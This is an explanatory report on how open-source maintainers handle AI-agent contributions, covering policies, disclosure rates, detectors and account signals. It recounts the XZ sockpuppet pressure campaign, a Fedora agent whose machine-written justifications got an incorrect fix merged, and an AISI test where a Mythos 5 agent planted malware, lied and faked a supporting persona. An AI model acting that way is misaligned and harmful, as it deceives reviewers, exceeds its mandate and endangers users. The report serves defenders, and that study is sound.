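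| "The fix works and users need it" | Does not address the rejection | Legitimate after adequate disclosure | Legitimate if it adds evidence |

Under a rule requiring human understanding, the person responsible for a patch must be able to explain it. If a maintainer asks why the patch checks a file's size twice, the contributor must answer correctly in their own words. Even an accurate answer would not meet the rule if an agent wrote and posted it. Maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label apparently unattended work "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. An agent could still reply while posing as that person.

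The rule in force on the day of the pull request also matters. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 dedicated AI policy files, of which 84 were created in 2026, and 51% had already been revised at least once. A contributor who followed last month's version can reasonably say so, and can also point out that the maintainers recently merged similar work. The Apache draft advises projects to delete any rule they won't enforce, which would help maintainers avoid the second objection.

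Asking for a rule change can be worthwhile. Fedora's council published a draft AI policy in September 2025. LWN's *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy* reports that the first version asked contributors to disclose significant AI help but did not require it. After a few days of criticism, a new draft made disclosure the expected practice and allowed exceptions only if a contributor could justify them. Changing the policy required at least two weeks of public discussion, then votes in favour from at least three of the eight council members and none against. A single reviewer could not have made these changes in a pull request thread. An agent could still pressure people in the policy discussion by repeatedly posting the same objection.

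These distinctions help maintainers recognise pressure, because they can compare the reply with the stated reason for rejection. They also make it easier to dismiss a fair complaint, since a maintainer who dislikes a contributor could call their work AI-generated and treat every objection as an attempt to evade the rule. Before describing a reply as pressure, the maintainer should be able to name the rule and say why they think it applies.

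### Judging code apart from its author

Some developers object to all rules about authorship, because a patch does the same thing whether a student, a company or an agent wrote it, and reviewers can read and test it. In Bitcoin Core's *doc* (2025), a discussion of a proposed instruction file for agents, one contributor argued that projects should try not to waste people's time and that whether the waste came from a language model "does not matter". The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, apply the same licensing and quality requirements whether or not a contributor used AI. MJ Rathbun's accusation of prejudice in the matplotlib dispute was a hostile version of the same idea.

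The objection seems right about whether the patch works. But the decision to merge it also depends on things maintainers cannot find in the code.

One is its origin. If a model has reproduced someone else's code without its licence, the project may have no right to distribute it, even though it could accept the same lines from their original author. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, bans AI-generated contributions partly because it considers their legal status unsettled. In the Fedora debate, one LWN reader replied that contributors have always had to ensure that their work complies with the project's licences. Another answered that a developer who copies code from a website can look for its licence, while a language model supplies none with its output. The second reader has a point, but its weight depends on how often models copy protected code.

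Review also takes time, and it is hard to tell from a patch how much it will take. Reviewers used to be able to treat a long, tidy patch as a sign that somebody had worked on it. The maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, found that an AI-assisted submission sometimes looked neat but "did nothing it said it did". A full review would catch such a patch, so the code can still be judged apart from its author, but the review would take far more time than the sender spent on the patch.

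Maintainers also review code partly to train people. Suppose a maintainer could fix the empty-file crash in 20 minutes but spends an hour helping a newcomer do it. The extra 40 minutes may save time later if the newcomer returns and needs less help. Hora and colleagues describe the traditional expectation that contributors will put in effort of their own in return for the reviewer's attention. A project has less reason to expect this from an unattended agent, which may keep nothing from the review and whose operator may never read it. Two of the policy revisions that the researchers examined barred AI from issues that were marked as easy and came with instructions. Their commit messages don't explain why, but a newcomer would learn most from those tasks.

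Maintainers also want someone who will be there to explain why a patch was written the way it was if it breaks another part of the library six months later. CloudNativePG, a database project, makes the human contributor solely responsible and does not accept "The AI generated it" as an answer. Many human contributors disappear after one patch, though, and a company might maintain an agent for years. So this concern is a better reason to require a reachable, responsible person than to assume that humans always stay.

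The maintainers' reasons justify different rules. Suppose a person studies the agent's patch, submits it unchanged and promises to maintain it. This would largely address the concerns about training new contributors and having someone to answer later questions, and a rule requiring human understanding would allow the patch. The code's origin would still be uncertain. Concerns about training and responsibility are therefore a good case for excluding unattended agents, but a ban on all AI-generated code needs another reason, such as the licensing risk.

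### How a ban can reward concealment

A ban also gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI. During the Fedora debate, project leader Jef Spaleta argued that a ban would not stop people from using AI tools and would "only serve to keep people from talking about how they use it". Maintainers would then lose information they need to judge both the patch and the replies.

Suppose a contributor cares only about getting a patch merged. Let *m* be the chance that maintainers merge it if they believe a person wrote it, and *d* the chance that they detect undisclosed AI use and reject it for that reason. Concealing AI use then succeeds with probability *m*(1 − *d*), which is 35% with invented values of 50% for *m* and 30% for *d*. Disclosure never succeeds under a ban, so concealment is the better choice. Under a rule that requires disclosure and doesn't penalize it, disclosure succeeds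 50% of the time and is the better choice. But if reviewers merge fewer than 35% of patches with disclosed AI use, concealment is again the better choice.

In a comment on LWN, a reader who disagreed with the case against banning AI contributions pointed out that communities do punish people they catch, and that a project could require every commit to state that its author used no language model. Such a rule, backed by sanctions, should deter someone with a ten-year reputation to lose, but an operator with a disposable account has much less at stake, and the statement is hard to check.

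On a project that bans AI contributions, maintainers should give little weight to a patch's lack of an AI disclosure, because admitting AI use would have gotten the patch refused. This holds even without knowing how often contributors comply with the ban, which can be measured separately. The ban also makes things harder for honest contributors whom maintainers wrongly suspect, because their denials look the same as false ones.

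## How often AI use is disclosed, and how undisclosed agents are detected

Nearly half of the AI policies on popular projects require disclosure, but Hora and Robbes noted that it was unclear whether the disclosures projects ask for ever appear in issues, pull requests and commits. In the projects where researchers have looked for disclosures, few pull requests contain one. Maintainers who want to know whether an agent wrote a message therefore usually have to infer it, and they can be wrong.

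### Disclosure in scientific Python projects

In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) counted disclosures of AI use in 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific Python projects by searching the text of pull requests and the lines of commit messages that credit contributors. Some projects give contributors a template that asks about AI use, so the researchers first deleted repeated template text to avoid counting the question as a disclosure.

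In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests from January to September 2026 included a disclosure of AI use. The median for the eight other projects was 4.56%. All eight ask about AI use in their templates, compared with three of the 11 quantum projects, which may explain part of the gap. But rates varied more within each group than between the groups, and 19 projects are too few to separate the effect of a template from other differences between them.

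One person can account for most of a project's disclosures. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. The project's rate is therefore almost no evidence of how often strangers who open pull requests there disclose AI use.

All these figures are lower bounds on AI use, because the method counts only what contributors wrote down. In a survey of the quantum software community that Li and colleagues also analysed, 715 of the 917 people who answered a question about AI (78%) said they used it for quantum tasks. Those tasks included reading papers and learning concepts, so the gap between 78% and 0.43% doesn't measure concealment. Many contributors who disclosed nothing probably broke no rule, because their project didn't require disclosure or they hadn't used AI for that change.

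Yang and colleagues note that contributors who used AI may also worry that reviewers will treat work marked as AI-assisted differently. Projects sometimes ask for less information for unrelated reasons. For example, according to Hora and colleagues, the Linux kernel stopped requiring model names in commit messages to avoid giving software companies free advertising.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

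"AI slop" is a common term for low-quality or low-value AI-generated work. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that someone had marked with this term or a similar one in the title or a label. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. They read the discussions and recorded what happened.

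| What happened | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| The author disclosed AI use at the start | 13.9% |
| The author disclosed it only after a maintainer asked | 1.6% |
| The author disclosed nothing | 84.5% |
| A maintainer alone flagged the pull request as slop | 97.5% |
| A maintainer closed it | 90.0% |
| A bot closed it | 5.9% |
| The author closed it | 4.1% |
| The author protested | 4.1% |

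The sample contains only work that somebody had already judged to be slop, so the 13.9% isn't a general disclosure rate. The 84.5% doesn't measure concealment either, because a maintainer can mistake a beginner's clumsy patch for a machine's. Two repositories, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied about 42% of the sample, but leaving them out barely changes the disclosure and protest figures. The researchers could not estimate how many projects reject such work without using these words, so they treat the total as a lower bound.

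The 4.1% who protested account for about 73 pull requests. Some of these authors questioned the decision, denied using AI or asked for the pull request to be reopened, and some attacked the maintainers, so the count mixes legitimate replies with pressure. The figure suggests that most people whose work gets this label don't dispute it in the thread, although the count would miss complaints published elsewhere.

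The low protest rate is only weak evidence that maintainers were mostly right about AI, though Raskin and colleagues take some reassurance from it. Half of the unmerged pull requests closed within about six hours, and a newcomer who gets a slop label and no explanation may leave without protesting. The paper describes most of the closures as unexplained, but its table of reasons lists only 439 unexplained closures, about a quarter, and 339 of those came from the two large repositories. In another 117 cases, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated, and bots gave that reason 54 times.

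### Traces that agents leave behind

Some coding agents leave traces even when the person using them doesn't disclose it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for these traces. An agent may commit code under its own account, add a signature to the commit message, attach its name to the developer's, or leave only a configuration file in the repository.

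Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's commits. In data up to autumn 2025, a search for the account of Anthropic's Claude Code found 28,154 commits. Adding a search for its signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, of which the account search had found 3.3%. The larger number is still a lower bound, because an unknown number of commits carry no trace.

Whether an agent is detected also depends on where someone looks. OpenAI's Codex appeared in 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 of its commits. They attribute this to projects that combine a pull request's commits into one when merging it, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code, by contrast, had very few pull requests for its number of commits. A maintainer checking an open pull request should therefore read its individual commits as well as its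 description.

A signature doesn't show how much the agent did. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, they had to separate commits an agent wrote from commits a person wrote and credited partly to an agent.

### Detectors for repetitive bots

Researchers were looking for unlabelled automation on GitHub before language models could argue coherently. The bots of that time updated dependencies or reported test results, and their output was repetitive. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (2020) describes a detector that combined three signals: the word "bot" in an author's name or email address, commit messages built from a template, and patterns in the author's activity.

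Repetitive comments can also reveal a bot. *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots* (Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues, 2020) presents BoDeGHa, a tool that groups an account's comments by similarity. An account with 100 comments in a single group is almost certainly a bot, while one with 36 comments in 36 groups is probably a person. On 2,000 accounts not used to train it, BoDeGHa caught 192 of 211 bots and wrongly flagged 13 of 1,789 people. Several of those 13 wrote little except "thank you" or "LGTM" (looks good to me).

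This approach is poorly suited to detecting AI agents. A language model's repeated polite rebuttals share few sentences, so the comments don't fall into groups. BoDeGHa also needs about ten comments to work reliably, and an agent in its first dispute may have posted only three. Golzadeh and colleagues wrote in 2020 that technology such as GPT-3, then a new language model, could make bots harder to tell from people.

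Accounts shared between a person and a tool were hard to classify even then. The researchers set aside 78 accounts that mixed human and bot comments, and when they ran the model on them, it classified 21 as bots and 57 as human. A follow-up, *Identifying bot activity in GitHub pull request and issue comments* (Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues, 2021), classified single comments instead of whole accounts. That suits shared accounts better, but the model relied on the text of each comment and was trained on the bots of its time.

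### Attribution from writing style

Newer detectors look for the style of particular agents. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, describes one meant for agents whose work arrives from developers' own accounts, without a bot mark. The system, also called AgenTag, takes four inputs from a pull request:

- its title and description
- its commit messages
- the lines of code it adds
- 41 measurements, such as the length of the description and how evenly the change is spread across files.

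A language model turns the text into lists of numbers, with similar passages getting similar numbers. AgenTag is then trained to adjust these numbers so that pull requests from the same agent are close together and those from different agents are far apart. It assigns a new pull request to the agent whose pull requests have the nearest average position, or reports an unknown agent if none is near. Its input excludes the signatures in which agents name themselves, so it relies mostly on writing habits.

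Ghaleb tested it on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. After cleaning, the dataset contained 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 labeled as human in AIDev.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the agent, with common agents counting for more | F1 of 0.96 |
| Name the agent, with all five counting equally | F1 of 0.84 |
| Tell agents from people, using all inputs | F1 of 0.89 |
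| Tell agents from people, using only title and description | F1 of 0.85 |
| The same, in projects absent from the training data | F1 of 0.81 |
| Notice an agent absent from the training data | AUC of 0.84 |

An F1 of 1 means perfect detection. The score of 0.96 is high largely because of Codex, which wrote 65% of the agents' pull requests and is easy to recognise because it writes so briefly. For Claude Code, with only 458 pull requests, the score was 0.56. Code alone worked poorly for telling agents from people, with an F1 of 0.65. Agents seem to differ from people, and from each other, mainly in how they describe a change.

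An AUC of 0.84 means that, given one pull request from a known agent and one from an unfamiliar agent, AgenTag will rate the known agent's as more familiar 84% of the time. This test compared agents only with other agents, so it doesn't measure how well AgenTag would distinguish a brand-new agent from a human stranger, which is what a maintainer would usually want to know. Ghaleb recommends using such flags for "triage rather than adjudication", meaning that they can be used to select pull requests for closer review but not to settle who wrote them.

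Agents also change, which can make them harder to identify. When Ghaleb trained AgenTag on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, its score for naming the agent (from text alone, with all five agents weighted equally) fell from 0.805 to 0.749. This drop occurred within seven months, and the newest data were more than a year old by autumn 2026. AgenTag was also built for pull requests, not for replies to reviewers, where an agent would usually apply pressure.

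The human labels are unreliable too. Ghaleb found that 334 (5%) of the 6,618 pull requests labeled human contained explicit signs of AI authorship. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a code review study that used AIDev, removed 1,044 pull requests from its human set after finding that bots and agents had made some of them. Some of AgenTag's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

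### What a detector can establish

When AgenTag correctly flags a pull request, a tool wrote the text, but a person may still have read it and may take responsibility for it. AgenTag can't have learned to distinguish these cases because its training data don't record them. AIDev, for example, identifies Claude Code's pull requests by a signature that is the same whether the developer checked every line or none.

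Some projects ask contributors how much of their code AI wrote. Hora and Robbes quote PicoClaw's disclosure form, which distinguishes code that AI wrote and the contributor reviewed, code that AI drafted and the contributor changed significantly, and code that the contributor mostly wrote. A detector that analyzes descriptions could give the same result for all three categories if the contributors had a chatbot write the descriptions.

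A flag also doesn't identify the operator. It can justify asking whether a person has reviewed the change and is available to discuss it, but it doesn't show whether either is true.

### Why the share of agents matters

The chance that a flag is correct depends on the share of threads that agents run. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 90% of agent-run threads (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of human-run threads unflagged (its specificity). On a sample with equal numbers of each, its F1 would be about 0.92, slightly better than AgenTag's 0.89.

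If agents run 300 of 1,000 threads, the detector flags 270 of those and 35 of the 700 that people run, so about 89% of its flags (270 of 305) are correct. If agents run only 50 of the 1,000, it flags 45 of those and about 48 of the other 950, so about 49% of its flags are correct.

| Agent-run threads in 1,000 | Agents flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |
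| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |

If agents run a share *b* of threads and a detector has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the chance that a flag is right is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). When agents run only 50 threads, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about one in 400 of the threads that people run if its flags are to be right 95% of the time.

Maintainers rarely know what share of their own project's contributions involves AI, and the published figures measure different things. GitHub estimated that agents started over 40% of all pull requests in September 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in repositories for AI research and development, and presents this as a minimum. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026,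 but it counts a project even if an agent did only a small part of the work. Khosravani and Mockus found that commits they could attribute to AI made up 6.7% of non-bot activity in March 2026, counting only projects with at least one such commit.

Most of these figures include agents working under a person's supervision. The share of threads in which an agent argues without supervision must be lower, perhaps much lower, so the second row of the table may fit a maintainer looking for those threads better than the first row does.

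Real false-alarm rates may also exceed 5%. One version of AgenTag classified 693 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests as more likely than not to be an agent's. About 130 of those carried explicit signs of AI. If people wrote all the others without AI, the false-alarm rate would be about 9%. At that rate, with 50 agent-run threads in 1,000, only about a third of flags would be correct. The true rate is probably lower, because some of those contributors had presumably used an agent and left no sign of it.

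### People wrongly accused

Suppose a contributor in São Paulo finds and fixes a bug herself, explains the fix in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate the explanation into English. A detector that relies on writing style might well flag her pull request because a chatbot wrote the English, even though she is the one taking part in the discussion. Neither Ghaleb nor Raskin and colleagues measured how often this happens to people writing in a second language, but a system that learns mostly from prose can be expected to make this kind of mistake.

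She would probably use the chatbot for her replies too, and a comment detector might flag each one. Five flags would then be hardly stronger evidence than one, because they would all have the same cause. A maintainer who has already decided that the account belongs to an agent might also read her third patient explanation as automated persistence, when she is only trying to be understood.

The detector may also mistake careful contributors for agents. Ghaleb read the 40 pull requests labelled "human" that the detector had rated most likely to be an agent's. Fourteen disclosed AI use. Another 16 had no disclosure but followed a structured template and the conventional style for commit messages, as agents often do. The contributors behind those 16 may have used an agent, or they may have carefully followed a project's instructions.

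If 50 of 1,000 threads were agent-run, a maintainer who closed every flagged thread would shut out about 48 people to stop 45 agents. Asking a question first takes more time but gives those people a chance to continue. Some projects use bots for this. Raskin and colleagues quote one on the browser extension Refined GitHub that tells authors, "If you're human and tested it, include a screenshot/video/gif". They also quote one on Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, that invites authors to resubmit if it closed their work in error. An agent could meet either request, so a response doesn't prove that the author is human, but a demonstration that the change works is useful even if an agent provides it.

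On a project that allows AI-assisted work, maintainers can often avoid accusing anyone by rejecting a patch for a specific problem, such as a failed build or another open pull request that already fixes the bug. If they were wrong about the author, the decision is still sound, and the contributor knows what to fix.

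## What an account's history and its supporters reveal

If a maintainer can't identify a message's author from its style, they can still look at the account. GitHub shows roughly how old the account is and what it has contributed to public projects, and the thread shows who else supports the change. Maintainers rely on these clues because they don't have time to investigate every stranger.

### What maintainers infer from a record

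An old account is less likely to be disposable, since someone who wants to push through one bad change and disappear would rarely register years ahead. But most new accounts presumably belong to students and other beginners. An old account can also have a new user if its owner lends it to an agent or loses control of the password, and someone can register an account and leave it idle until it is old enough to seem trustworthy.

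Past contributions are better evidence. Merged changes show that other maintainers found the work acceptable, and they give the account's owner a reputation to lose. Unmerged pull requests are much weaker evidence. A reviewer who counted only the pull requests of Kai Gritun, the agent that emailed PouchDB's maintainer, would have seen an unusually active contributor.

Even a long record of good work doesn't necessarily make an attack less likely. Suppose 1,000 people send a project their first patch, and ten of them plan to harm it. Two years later, 50 of the 990 honest contributors are still active, along with one of the ten attackers. The share of attackers has risen from 1% to about 2% because honest contributors left at a higher rate. These numbers are invented, and the share would fall if attackers left at a higher rate instead. Maintainers can't measure which is true of their own project.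 By then they know the quality of a contributor's code, but an attacker waiting for an opportunity has good reason to write good patches too.

Support from other users can show that a change matters to people besides its author, provided those users are independent. A maintainer usually judges their independence from the same limited evidence: the age of their accounts, their other activity and when they joined the thread.

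### XZ Utils: little-known accounts press for a new maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools that many Linux systems include. For years one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, was responsible for it. Russ Cox, then a researcher at Google, described how Collin came to share control in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. More followed, and Collin had accepted four of them by 22 April 2022. That day, a newcomer called Jigar Kumar complained that another was still waiting. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote. In May, a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow. He said his resources were too limited and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

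The messages became harsher in June. Kumar told Ens that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. A week later Kumar accused Collin of choking the project. Ens, who was gentler, said he was sorry about Collin's health, added that "the community desires more", and suggested handing over either the main version or the Java one. On 29 June, less than ten weeks after the first complaint, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

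Jia Tan was merging changes directly by the end of 2022. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that ran the affected software. The developer Andres Freund noticed it and warned the public on 29 March.

These emails fit the definition of pressure well because they would have pushed Collin towards a handover whether or not Jia Tan was trustworthy, and they made refusing look like neglecting the users. A content classifier might have flagged Kumar's accusation, but probably not Ens's sympathetic email, which supported the same demand.

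Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, many people think somebody created the accounts for this purpose and then abandoned them. Schneier, in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, quotes an Ars Technica report that Kumar, Ens and several others who joined in had never before appeared on the mailing list. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. In March 2024 Debian, a Linux distribution, received requests from another group of unknown addresses to adopt the version containing the backdoor, and did so two days later. This evidence is circumstantial, but the similar pattern two years apart makes it fairly strong.

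Collin had much less evidence in 2022. He could see that the complainers were new to the list, but real users also tend to write for the first time when something annoys them, and LWN describes criticism of slow maintainers as common in open source. The accounts' later silence is one of the best clues that they were false, but he couldn't have seen it while he was deciding.

Jia Tan's backdoor came two years and four months after the account's first patch, and most of the work in between was useful. If Collin had checked that history more carefully, he would probably have trusted the account more. Checking the supporters would have helped more, but he had no obvious reason to connect them with Jia Tan, who was helping him.

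Nothing suggests that an AI agent took part in the campaign. It required years of skilled work on patches and several invented people to complain about delays, but agents could now do much of that work for less.

### Fedora: an agent behind an established account

On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on testing Fedora, wrote to an established contributor and copied in Fedora's developer and testing mailing lists. He believed the contributor was running an AI agent without supervision. In his opening, quoted in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), he thanked the contributor for trying to fix things but called the results "kind of erratic".

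Williamson had been reading the account's history in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker, and had found dozens of bugs that the account had assigned to itself after sending a supposedly related pull request to the project that develops the software. As far as he could tell, the account holder didn't maintain any of the affected Fedora packages and so couldn't deliver the fixes to users. The account also closed bugs as soon as the project that develops the software had merged a fix, before it reached Fedora. Some of the account's comments repeated the original report, according to It's FOSS, while others were plausible but wrong.

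The most serious problem was in Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The account submitted an incorrect fix there and answered objections with machine-written justifications, which Williamson said "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". The developer on the Anaconda team remembered the exchange differently, but in both versions a reviewer accepted incorrect explanations.

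Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* and The Context (2026), a summary of LWN's coverage, supply most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | The Anaconda team released version 45.5, which included two related pull requests from the account. |
| 27 May | Williamson posted his message. Later that day he reported that the account holder said his credentials had been compromised and denied any involvement with the AI system. |
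| About 28 May | Martin Kolman, an Anaconda maintainer, confirmed that the team had reverted the disputed change. He suggested withdrawing the 45.5 build from Fedora. |
| 2 June | The team released version 45.6, which removed the changes that had shipped. |

The reports repeat the account holder's statement without independently confirming it. But whether the owner or an intruder ran the agent, the account's history reflected the owner's judgement, not the agent's. LWN concluded that an agent using an account with a legitimate history has a good chance of persuading busy maintainers.

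The same history did help expose the problem once somebody read it as a sequence of actions. Each reviewer had seen one or two odd exchanges, while Williamson saw dozens of similar ones across many packages. A sudden change in an account's pace, subjects or habits is a good reason to ask its owner what has happened. It doesn't prove that an agent is involved, because people also change jobs or have a free week.

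Where the maintainer asks also matters. Williamson wrote to the contributor outside the pull request thread and had an answer by the end of the day. In the thread, the agent could have answered in the contributor's place. Email is safer unless the intruder can read it too, so the best route is one that the maintainer and the contributor had already used with each other.

### The AISI test: a second identity endorses the first

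In the XZ case, the complaints came from accounts that seemed separate from the contributor they helped. In AISI's July 2026 test, one agent acted as both the contributor and the supporter. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent's attempt lasted 34 hours.

The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the live internet. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

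Most of these 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent following one plan, so they were not 19 separate incidents. They also don't show how much worse one model is than the other. The two had similar numbers of runs (43 and 35), but The Hacker News points out that AISI hasn't established that they ran under matching conditions.

The agent in the most serious run wrongly believed that myNetwork, a real open-source program for scanning networks, was connected to its task. The people in myNetwork's discussion thread did not know about a test. They saw an account named miraholt31 open a pull request to fix a crash. The account reported "a quick self-review" and called the change ready to merge.

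An outsider, Sinan Can Demir, posted the warning that the pull request contained hidden malware. Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his portfolio, according to Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*.

Miraholt31 denied it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the account also claimed at one point that the suspicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing, and that it kept asking the maintainer to merge the change. Then a second account, which presented itself as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork, said she had reviewed the code and seen no malware. Miraholt31 thanked her for the "independent verification", a phrase from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026)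 reproduces.

The endorsement almost worked on Demir. He told Reuters that he had assumed he was dealing with a human, because the other side was clearly lying, and that the replies made him wonder whether he had accused somebody unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked it with help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons. False support can therefore help a bad change by making a critic give up, even if it never persuades the maintainer.

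### Judging the supporters in that thread

The agent had created both accounts for the purpose, so neither could have had a real history of using the program, which was a fair reason for suspicion. But Demir apparently had no standing in the project either, and he had come to GitHub partly to build up a record. A maintainer who judged the three participants by reputation would have had little reason to prefer Demir, who was right, and the other two were both telling the maintainer that nothing was wrong.

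Demir's and Brandt's claims differed more than their records did. Demir said that a particular piece of code was malicious, so the maintainer could look at it or ask someone else to. Brandt said that she had found nothing, which the maintainer couldn't check. It is useful to ask an unknown supporter for something that would help even if the account turned out to be fake, such as steps that reproduce the crash. An agent might supply the steps, but the maintainer could still use them.

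Timing is a weaker clue than it seems, because an agent can delay a supporter's comment that maintainers may suspect if it arrives seconds after a rebuttal. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent timed endorsements to look independent, according to a summary of the model's reasoning. AISI could see this because it had the agent's logs, which no maintainer would have.

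AISI observed a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, although some agents went beyond what was permitted even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Its investigation found no real-world harm from the incident.

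Follow-up tests suggest that Mythos 5 didn't attack only because it mistook the target for part of a simulation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the model continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no link to the test. Anthropic restarted the run from a chosen point in its transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The 83% doesn't measure how often the model would reach that point by itself. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) gives a better guide to that, reporting that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people or organisations, though the test had safeguards switched off.

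Researchers disagree about the episode, mostly about why it happened and who should answer for it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of agents going rogue can hide the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because similar incidents have involved models from several developers. The episode matters more immediately to maintainers because it showed that a model available in 2026 could keep up two identities in one argument well enough to make an informed person doubt himself.

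The agent skipped the slow part of the XZ campaign, which was building a record. The security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts. An operator could plausibly have agents make small, useful contributions from many accounts for months before asking for anything. None of these cases shows an agent doing that, but the tactic would make an account's age and record much less reassuring.

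### Contributor labels and the hold on newcomers

The mildest remedy is to show maintainers an account's history. GitHub (2026) lists a change from 9 April 2026 that adds contributor role labels to the pull request lists of public repositories, so maintainers can see them before opening a request. A label might show that the author is new to the project or already a member.

In the AISI case, a label could have shown the maintainer that miraholt31 was a newcomer. It would not have helped with Brandt, because the listed labels describe accounts that open pull requests and Brandt only commented. The XZ emails were on a mailing list, where GitHub's labels don't appear. An equivalent label there would have marked Kumar and Ens as new, but it would also have marked Jia Tan as an established contributor.

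The Fedora case is less clear because a role label describes an account's relationship to one repository. The contributor was known in Fedora, but that doesn't show how much he had worked on Anaconda. If the account was new there, a label marking it as new would have served as a warning only until the team merged one of its changes.

Labels do fairly little harm to newcomers, because they can still take part. But a busy reviewer may leave their work until last, and a beginner whose first patch waits two months may not send another.

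GitHub also holds back automated tests on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them. According to The Hacker News, this hold left the agent's tests waiting for approval. The account therefore had no passing tests to cite when it asked for a merge. The hold would not have affected an account with earlier merged work, and it delays honest newcomers. That delay seems reasonable for a project whose maintainers check the queue regularly.

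### Limits on who may open pull requests

Since 13 February 2026, GitHub has also let maintainers choose in a repository's settings who can create pull requests. The strictest limit allows them only from people who already have access to the project.

That would have stopped the agent in the AISI test before it could start an argument, and the pull requests to Anaconda too, unless the Fedora contributor's account had access. It would have excluded Jia Tan in 2021 if applied to patches on XZ's mailing list, but also everyone else who might have given the maintainer badly needed help. It would not have affected the emails from Kumar and Ens, who sent complaints rather than code.

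For a newcomer, this is close to a ban on contributing code. Suppose strangers send a project 40 pull requests a year, of which 12 are worth merging and one is malicious. The limit keeps out the malicious one but also the 12, including any from people who would have become regular contributors. If the project has three active reviewers who would have caught the attack anyway, it loses a lot for little benefit. A single exhausted maintainer who can't review even ten of the 40 may reasonably adopt the limit.

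Limiting comments is riskier than limiting pull requests. If myNetwork had let strangers submit code but not comment, it would have blocked Demir's warning about the change along with Brandt's endorsement. A project that wants fewer unsolicited patches can restrict pull requests and still let anyone report a problem.

### Vouching by known members

Explicit vouching lets a project accept pull requests from a stranger, but only after a known member has said publicly that the stranger may contribute. The member might have met the person, worked with them elsewhere or read a useful bug report from them.

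The agent in the AISI test would not have met this requirement at first. Brandt's support would not have counted, because nobody had vouched for Brandt either. The agent would have needed to win over a real member. That is much harder than opening a second account, though the XZ attacker managed it.

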